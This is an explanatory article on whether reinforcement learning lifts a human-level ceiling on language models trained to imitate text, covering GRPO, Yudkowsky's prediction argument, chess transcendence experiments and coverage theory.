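# Whether reinforcement learning lifts a human-level ceiling on systems trained to imitate human text

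## Predicting text, imitating people and learning from outcomes

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers adjust the program until it predicts an enormous body of existing text well, most of it written by people. Some later stages also train the model to imitate text, using examples the developers have picked. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

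A system that learns by copying people might end up only about as good as people, while one that learns from success and failure might have no such limit. Programs trained by reinforcement learning found new strategies and surpassed human players at games such as Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the high hopes for reinforcement learning on language models to that record. Language models have also done well in mathematics. By July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But such models are trained both to imitate human text and by reinforcement learning, so their scores alone cannot show whether imitation had set a limit or, if it had, whether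 reinforcement learning lifted it.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, a model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside it) gives each token $x_t$ a probability $p_t$ that depends on the tokens before it. The model's loss on that text is

$$\text{loss} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T)$$

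Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over the whole collection of texts. The loss is large when the model gives little probability to the token that comes next in the text. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after the first five words, that token adds about 0.22 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the model gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.05, the token adds about 3.0, and training shifts the parameters to make that probability higher next time.

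The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and in this sense prediction is imitation. Suppose seven in ten writers get a certain sum right and the other three all give the same wrong answer. The best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong answer 0.3. A model that was certain of the right answer would be better at arithmetic but would have a higher loss.

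A model with no training beyond this is a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model further to reproduce the responses. After SFT, the model replies that the capital is Paris. SFT uses the same loss as above, though developers often leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

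Pretraining and SFT are both imitation learning, since both train a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. The demonstrator, whose behaviour is recorded, can be a person or another model. In Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, the SFT stage used about a million examples, most of which came from other language models. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. Distillation complicates the idea of a human limit on imitation, because the model being imitated may itself have learned by reinforcement.

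### Rewarding attempts that pass a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems and an automatic way to check answers, but no example responses. In the notation of Yue and colleagues, the model produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a verifier returns a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training maximises the average reward over the model's own responses. In Lambert's example, the problem is to sum all primes below 20. The model adds them up in writing and ends with 77. A short program extracts that number and compares it with the stored answer, and the reward is 1 because they match. For code, the verifier runs the model's program against a set of tests.

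This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. Someone had to supply the problem and the answer 77, but nobody supplied the working, and the model can reach 77 by a method that no person would use.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the algorithm in which it is easiest to see how a reward changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls it a natural default for RLVR. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to estimate how promising a half-finished response is, which is hard when the only reward arrives at the end. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares several attempts at the same problem.

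One step goes like this. The model makes $G$ separate attempts at a question, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the correct attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones, scaled by these advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts.

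If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. He also gives the counter-argument that the model may learn most from questions with a single success.

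If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the question produces no update from reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward is scarcest in domains or styles of reasoning that the model has not encountered before. Reinforcement of this kind therefore starts from answers that the predictor already gets right occasionally. This is why theorists care about coverage, the probability that a base model assigns to complete correct responses.

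The full GRPO objective adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing that ratio far from 1 in a single round. The last term keeps the model near a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

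*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's best-known use of the method, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The limit on drift was loose, because $\beta$ was 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American invitational mathematics contest for high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

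### Chains of thought

The reward in that run depended on the final answer and on whether the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. It helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A longer chain therefore gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

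The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded immediately gave the answer "sugar cube", then stretched the meaning of each line to fit. A model with a chain of thought worked through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

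An ordinary model can produce a chain of thought when asked to think step by step. A reasoning model produces a long one by default because of its training. The outcome reward was enough to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero do this. Its responses grew steadily longer during training and came to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, though this training included no examples of either. These behaviours may not have been new to the model, since pretraining text contains many examples of people checking their work.

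RLVR is the usual way to make a reasoning model, but not the only one. Lambert describes two main routes, a large reinforcement learning run or a large round of SFT on the outputs of a model that has already been through such a run. Many developers combine the two. Training for DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, began with SFT on a few thousand worked examples, followed by a round of reinforcement learning, another of SFT and another of reinforcement learning.

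### What a human-level ceiling could mean

The claim that imitation stops at human level is older than reasoning models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies skipping SFT with a similar claim, that human examples cap the performance of a model that has to replicate them. The claim is clear enough when there is one demonstrator, but pretraining text has millions of authors, so "as good as the source" could refer to at least three levels.

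The lowest human-level ceiling is the level of an ordinary person who writes about the subject. The next is the level of the best author on each task, which no individual reaches on every task, since nobody is both the best cryptographer and the best lawyer. The highest is the sum of human knowledge, which includes everything people know between them and what would follow from combining facts that different people hold.

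That last level has no sharp boundary. It is more useful to limit human knowledge to what people have worked out, plus fairly direct combinations of it, and to exclude results that need a long search nobody has made. Any new theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so if human knowledge included everything those axioms imply, no proof could go beyond it.

Even a formal definition can straddle these levels. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, say that an imitator $h$ transcends its demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$ when its average reward on a test is higher than that of the best single one:

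$$R_{\mathrm{test}}(h) > \max_{i} R_{\mathrm{test}}(f_i)$$

On an exam that mixes law and cryptography, a model that only matches the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on ciphers satisfies this inequality. It scores higher than each of them overall without beating either in their own field. On an exam in law alone, satisfying the inequality would mean that the model had beaten the best lawyer in the data.

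A contest problem shows how far apart the levels can be. Suppose a thousand people have posted solutions and one is right. A predictor that reproduces this mix solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts, which matches the authors' average. If further training raises its success rate to one in two, it is far above the typical author, who fails. But if the one successful author gets problems of this kind right nine times in ten, the system is still below the best author, and it has added nothing to what people collectively know.

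Reinforcement could produce that change, though slowly at first. With 16 attempts to a group, about one group in 63 would contain a correct solution, and the rest would produce no update. Prompting might also produce the change without any reinforcement. If the prompt presents the text as the work of an olympiad medallist, the most likely continuation may be closer to what the successful author wrote. On AIME, DeepSeek compares R1-Zero with the average human entrant, whom it clearly beat, but this comparison doesn't show how it did against the best entrants.

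All of these are limits on output, meaning what a system writes or does. They are separate from limits on the cognition inside the system, and neither kind implies the other. Predicting a text can take abilities that writing it did not. A chemist who records a melting point reads it off an instrument, but a model that predicts the number has to recall it or work it out. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) tested people and models on the same ordinary web text and found that people were consistently worse at guessing the next token than even small models such as GPT-2-large. GPT-2-large does not write at an expert level, so a system can be superhuman at prediction and still produce ordinary output. A system can also reach an exceptional answer without exceptional cognition, through a very large number of unremarkable attempts and a reliable check.

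The ceiling matters for safety because some researchers have hoped that a system that only copies people will not exceed human abilities. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) predicts that an imitator would act mostly as its human mentor would. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner meant to keep events close to what the demonstrator would have caused. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar safety benefit from imitating safe humans, but says the basic drawback is that there is no reason to expect such a model to become more capable than those humans.

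## Whether imitation alone stops at human level

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gave the best-known rebuttal of the idea that an imitator cannot surpass its source. His argument covers any model trained to predict text, not only OpenAI's GPT models, and is mostly about the cognition that prediction might require. Whether a model can outperform those who produced its training data is a separate question, which researchers have tested by training models on deliberately weak demonstrators.

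### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky considers the task of predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, giving as much probability as possible to the word that really comes next. He says the difficulty of this task is not capped at human intelligence, or even at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

Yudkowsky's main example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Someone writing a line can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8633. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 before it can predict 89. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still write the line easily, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. He does not expect any GPT to factor such products. The example shows only that a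 predictor may need more ability than the author it predicts. The difficulty also depends on the order of the text, since a line that gave the primes first would be easy to complete.

Ordinary text contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists may not have foreseen. A writer may spend days on a paragraph, while the model has a fixed and fairly small amount of computation for each token. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a particular author will make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to play all of that person's mistakes but need not be prone to them herself.

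Yudkowsky concludes that the training task keeps rewarding greater ability past the human level. He also calls the task harder than being an actual human, and infers that models would be unlikely to solve it by thinking as humans do. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes much the same case. The view that imitation stops at human level is still a natural one to hold, and the AGI Friday writer was confused about the point for a long time.

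### What the critics accept

In a reply, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that prediction has no human-level cap but rejects the comparison with being human. Kulveit argues that human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and that this task has no upper limit either. Kulveit's example is a friend who worked on the data behind the detection of the Higgs boson, which took a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by guessing its next sensory input and adjusting itself to guess better. If so, people and language models face much the same open-ended task, though they differ in the data they receive, how they are built and how much computation they can use.

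In the discussion below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. The next reply, probably also Kulveit's, calls this comparison a type error because predicting the internet is a task with no set standard, while being human is a level of performance. Once both have a standard, neither ranks clearly above the other, since people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 can't do what a human brain does as well as a human. A phone can store a random number with 50,000 digits, which no person could remember, but this doesn't make the phone more capable overall.

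This criticism of the wording seems right, and Yudkowsky's next restatement was narrower. He wrote that the post was a response to people who think copying human text cannot make a system smarter than the text, on the grounds that copying would never require abilities humans lack. The critic agreed that those people are wrong. The inference that such a system would think unlike humans is weaker, though. Kulveit points out that the way to predict someone's systematic mistakes with the least computation may be to reproduce the process that causes them. In that case, limited computation would push a model towards thinking like the people who wrote its training text.

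A more damaging objection is that training may produce nothing close to the best possible predictor. Kulveit notes that some people would love to predict winning lottery numbers, but that this desire is little evidence of what they can do. A model with limited computation would do better to use it on common, learnable patterns than on lists of primes. Another commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so by that standard the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a program can win a third of its games without doing anything impressive.

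Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the argument needs only a model at the human level that could lower its loss by improving, not a perfect predictor. The finding that small models predict ordinary text better than people do supports them. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every one of them. Practice made little difference. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

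Some of the models' lead over people may come from the unusual way models split text into tokens, because the gap narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have done better by storing more general knowledge than people do, and could still be poor at planning. Neither point implies a cap at human level, because small models passed that level and larger ones kept improving.

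None of this makes a model's writing better than that of the people it imitates, because a perfect imitation includes their mistakes. One commenter on the post asked whether a model's most useful thinking is what it does internally to predict text, or the human reasoning it reproduces in the text it predicts. Asked how a news story will turn out, a model could guess directly, or it could write out a person's step-by-step reasoning and take the answer from that. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. The commenter expected each method to work better on some questions, and copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work.

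Another reader, reviewing Yudkowsky's post later, thought that by 2024 it no longer mattered in practice what a model trained only on human text could do, because developers were also using synthetic data and reward-based training. But we can't tell what reward-based training adds without knowing what imitation does alone.

### Errors that build on one another

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a model's errors build up as it writes, which would put the limit well below human level for long pieces of work. The model is trained to predict from text that other people wrote, but when it writes, it predicts from its own text, and each slightly odd token takes it further from anything it has seen. A model commenting on a chess game might write that White has lost a queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of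 how to recover, and it carries on as if the queen were gone.

In the simplest version, each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being a fatal error, independently of the others. A response of $n$ tokens then comes out sound with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one fatal error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token response has about a 37% chance of containing none, and a 10,000-token response has about a 0.005% chance. These figures assume that the model can't repair its errors. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the 10,000-token response has about a 90% chance of succeeding.

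People correct themselves in writing, so an imitator has examples of self-correction to learn from, but early chatbots were bad at it. One commenter who played chess against ChatGPT found that asking whether a move was legal almost never made it change the move. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long responses include checks of earlier steps and show that a language model can recover from its errors. However, that model learned by reinforcement, which trains a model on its own text and so addresses what LeCun sees as the cause of the problem.

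*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* distinguishes this problem from another that critics often confuse with it, in which a model fails because training it to predict each token from the correct preceding text taught it the wrong thing. The paper attributes the failure it studies to this kind of training, not to the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models share. A model with this fault would still fail even if it got better at checking its output as it wrote.

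### Averaging out mistakes

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) found plenty of technical work on imitation learning but little discussion of whether human performance is a ceiling for it. The simplest way for an imitator to outperform the people it copies is majority voting, which is an old method.

Suppose three experts answer every question on a true-or-false test. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two are right is

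$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with eleven such experts the figure is about 75%. If all the experts get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 60% of the time however many of them vote. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting makes things worse, and the majority of three independent experts is right just 35.2% of the time.

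A language model can reproduce this vote through a setting called temperature. Training on the experts' answers teaches the model what share of them gave each answer, $q(y)$. Temperature, written $\tau$, then changes how the model draws its own answer:

$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the model samples answers in the proportions it learned. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, it gives nearly all the probability to the most popular answer. If 60% of writers give one answer and 40% another, the first has a probability of 0.98 at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature uses no reward or answer key, so this is still imitation with a different way of sampling.

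Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that in one idealised setting the change in sampling is necessary. They assume that $k$ experts all answer the same mix of questions equally often, and that the learner has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The learned model $\hat f$ is then simply the average of the experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and so is its expected reward:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

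A model trained only to imitate experts cannot beat the best of them when sampled at temperature 1. It performs like the average expert, so it matches the best one only if all are equally good. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the experts' most common answer would do so. This can happen even with a single expert. If the expert knows every answer but sometimes responds at random, the right answer is still the most common one in the data, and sampling at low temperature removes the random responses.

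A low temperature helps only when the right answer is the most common one. In the earlier example, where a thousand people posted solutions to a contest problem and only one was right, a low temperature would lead the model to repeat the most common wrong answer.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had proposed a thought experiment in which a model is trained on every chess game played by humans and none played by computers. The commenter expected the model to learn human chess, however brilliantly it played, and a program built to win to still beat it easily. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind, using only games by weak players.

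The researchers made three training sets from about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, keeping only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on each set. The training data contained each game's moves as text and its result, but not the board, the players' ratings or the rules. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The model forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

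At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their best demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its best demonstrators.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the way weak players lose, by making a run of reasonable moves and then a blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, the vote removes most of the blunders.

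Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player with random errors added, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 players isn't just random errors. To check, they looked at positions that came up more than 100 times and found that players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. This check covered only three datasets and missed most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. A toy experiment also suggests that diversity matters. Five artificial experts labelled random data with different amounts of noise, and a model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low.

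The games are also a small test of the idea that errors must accumulate. The first model's games against the weakest Stockfish level lasted about 38 moves on average. Retries can't have helped the model much, because at a temperature of 0.001 a second try gives almost the same move as the first. It did have some help from its opponent, which made half the moves in its input.

These models had higher ratings than the best demonstrator in their data, not just the typical one. They were still far from the limits of what people know about chess. One of the programs the researchers used to calibrate their ratings had itself learned from human players rated between 1900 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

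### Drawing on specialists

Abreu and colleagues extended this work to authors who know different things. They invented a world of people and places, generated text about it from simulated authors, and trained small language models on that text. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them in pretraining.

Their first experiment repeats the vote under harder conditions. A hundred authors each know 20% of the facts and hold false beliefs about the rest, yet a model trained on their writing answers over 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because their errors are independent, so for a typical fact about 20 authors agree on the truth while the other 80 hold many different false beliefs. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stays close to 20%.

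Real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and then the vote fails. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For two authors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both by this route, without any vote, requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is how well an author answers question $x$, and $g$ is that author's share of the text about it. In words, the better author on a question should also tend to be the one who writes more about it.

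Suppose that on the earlier exam, which is half law and half cryptography, a lawyer gets 90% of the law questions and 20% of the cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Both score 55%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that reproduces the mix also scores 55%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$, even at temperature 1. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which assumed that everyone answers every question equally often.

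In the matching experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and gave each author only 1% or 10% of the total. With enough authors, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when authors kept more closely to their own areas. Like the model in the exam, this one beats every individual overall but does not exceed the best author on any one task.

In the hardest experiment, Abreu and colleagues tested a model on facts that no single author knew. For example, if one author knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that place, answering who governs the person's birthplace requires both facts. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with up to 80,000 examples that combined facts within a single author's expertise. Although the model learned nearly all the separate facts, it correctly answered only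 34% of the questions that required facts from different authors, compared with about 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rephrasing the separate facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly, because each step was then a fact that some author had supplied.

Here the imitator goes beyond the best author on each question, but only by directly combining things people had already written, so it stays within collective human knowledge. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that none of its demonstrators had.

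Text that gives a result before the steps leading to it, like the list of primes, might train a predictor to exceed human ability, though this is speculative. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined training a very good predictor on chess games that name the winner before listing the moves. Asked to continue a game that White is going to win, it would have to supply winning moves, and at the extreme it might play better than any human in the data. The commenter thought the loss would permit such abilities, but that real training methods and architectures would fall far short of the most extreme ones.

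## What theory says reward can add to a predictor

Voting and specialisation work best when the right answer is already common in the text. Reward can also work when the right answer is rare, because a check can pick out the one correct attempt in a thousand. Theorists have worked out, under simplified assumptions, how much this selection can improve a predictor and what it requires of the predictor.

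### The best policy under a penalty

Without clipping and the rescaling of rewards, the GRPO objective for a single prompt comes down to

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability of response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability and $r(y)$ is the reward. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

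$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$, and substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy (a model's way of choosing responses) is therefore $\pi^*$, the base model's distribution with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

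Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model succeeds with probability $p$. The best policy then succeeds with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000, which raises a base probability of 0.001 to about 0.96. A base probability of $10^{-20}$ rises only to about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, and a base probability of zero does not change.

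The reweighting leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged. If the base model writes one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, so does $\pi^*$. Sampling from the base model many times and discarding most of the wrong answers would give the same distribution without training. In this formula, reward adds only selection among responses the base model can already produce, although raising the success rate from 0.1% to 96% is a large practical change.

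How much selection the formula allows depends heavily on $\beta$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's value of 0.001 would give a factor of about $10^{434}$, enough to turn $10^{-20}$ into near certainty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation loosens the limit further. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that it replaces the exponent $1/\beta$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p) + \varepsilon}}$$

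where $p$ is now the success rate after the previous round and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is over 300 instead of 10. Mroueh proves that if repeated rounds settle at some success rate, it is higher than the base model's, provided the base model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The proof assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum. When the starting probability is $10^{-20}$, that is a very strong assumption, because training would first have to come across the correct response.

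Developers can also leave the penalty out, as in the form of GRPO that *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) analyses. In the simplified model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which treats each response as one arm of a slot machine, the penalty pulls the log-odds of success back towards their starting value, more strongly the further they have moved. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same top score, including policies that use solutions the base model would never write. The objective no longer determines which of these policies training will reach, or requires a probability of zero to stay zero.

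But the model still learns only from responses it produces. In the analysis without a penalty, the weight on the contrast between a question's right and wrong attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.03 at $p = 0.001$ and $10^{-10}$ at $p = 10^{-20}$. A rare success gets a large advantage, but it occurs too seldom for that to keep the weight from shrinking. So dropping the penalty removes a limit on where training could end up, but the model still has to find a correct answer in the first place.

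### When no attempt succeeds

The weight above is an average over unlimited attempts, while real training uses small groups. With 16 attempts at a problem and a success probability of 0.001, the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{16} \approx 0.984$$

The model therefore learns nothing about that problem from about 98% of groups, which makes training slow but still workable. At a probability of $10^{-20}$, training would be hopeless. If DeepSeek had spent all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts on one such problem, the chance of even one success would have been about one in 19 trillion.

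Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with small open models. They rewarded a model only if its response contained the whole of a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Models also failed to learn it after the researchers had used fine-tuning to push its probability close to zero.

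These results don't establish a threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. The two models differ in size as well as starting probability, and a longer run or larger groups might have given the smaller one enough successes to learn from.

The missing signal particularly affects pass-or-fail rewards. Clay and colleagues also tried a graded reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. A response slightly closer to the target earns slightly more, so the model can improve before it succeeds. They found that a model can learn behaviour to which it originally gave almost no probability if the reward is sufficiently detailed and accurate.

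However, someone has to know enough to write such a reward. Computing edit distance requires the exact target. For a mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues had another language model give partial credit for any of five components of the known solution, but nobody has a list of these components for an unsolved problem.

### What prediction passes on to reinforcement

If reinforcement needs a model that sometimes succeeds, the next question is whether training on text produces one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that next-token prediction tends to give a model good coverage of the responses in its data. They measure coverage by comparing a predictor $\hat\pi$ with a target policy $\pi$, such as a competent solver:

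$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that the target policy, given a randomly drawn prompt $x$, produces a response that the predictor was at least $N$ times less likely to produce. A low value therefore means good coverage. Suppose the target policy writes a certain solution half the time and the predictor writes it once in a thousand attempts. The ratio is 500, so the predictor fails to cover this solution at $N = 100$ but covers it at $N = 1{,}000$.

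The number $N$ corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-$N$ sampling, where the model makes $N$ attempts and a checker keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that, with roughly $N$ attempts, this does as well as the target policy except for a shortfall of about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Good coverage is therefore sufficient for best-of-$N$ to work well. It is also necessary in a worst-case sense, because for any predictor and target there is some task on which best-of-$N$ falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Chen and colleagues do not prove the same for reinforcement learning, and they say that the minimal conditions for it to work are unclear.

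The paper's main theorem shows that, with high probability, the model that best fits its training examples covers the data better as the number of examples grows relative to the richness of its model class. Part of the bound also shrinks as the budget $N$ grows, so a larger budget makes up for more of the predictor's faults. Response length does not appear explicitly in the bound, which matters because a long solution gives a predictor many chances to make a mistake.

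The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, and that the data are independent prompt-response pairs. To apply it to a task, Chen and colleagues also assume that a reasonable share of the responses in the data are correct. If 10% of the responses are correct, and the predictor fails to cover 1% of the data at level $N/10$, then best-of-$N$ has a shortfall of about 10%.

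This last assumption could impose a human-level ceiling. Under the theorem, a predictor can learn to produce whatever the writers of its training text produce often enough, including what only the better writers produce, and reward can then make that more common. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out solutions that none of those writers would produce.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

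Developers usually judge pretraining by its average loss. That average can hide responses to which the model assigns far too little probability, and coverage depends on those responses.

Suppose 90% of prompts are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type, and each prompt has one right response. Model A gives the right response a probability of 0.5 on both types, for an average loss of 0.69. Model B gives it 0.99 on the common type and 0.002 on the rare type, for an average loss of 0.63. Model B is the better predictor, but given 16 attempts at each prompt, it finds the right response to only 3% of the rare ones, while model A almost always finds it on both types. A developer who chose the model with the lower loss would have a worse starting point for reinforcement learning on the rare prompts.

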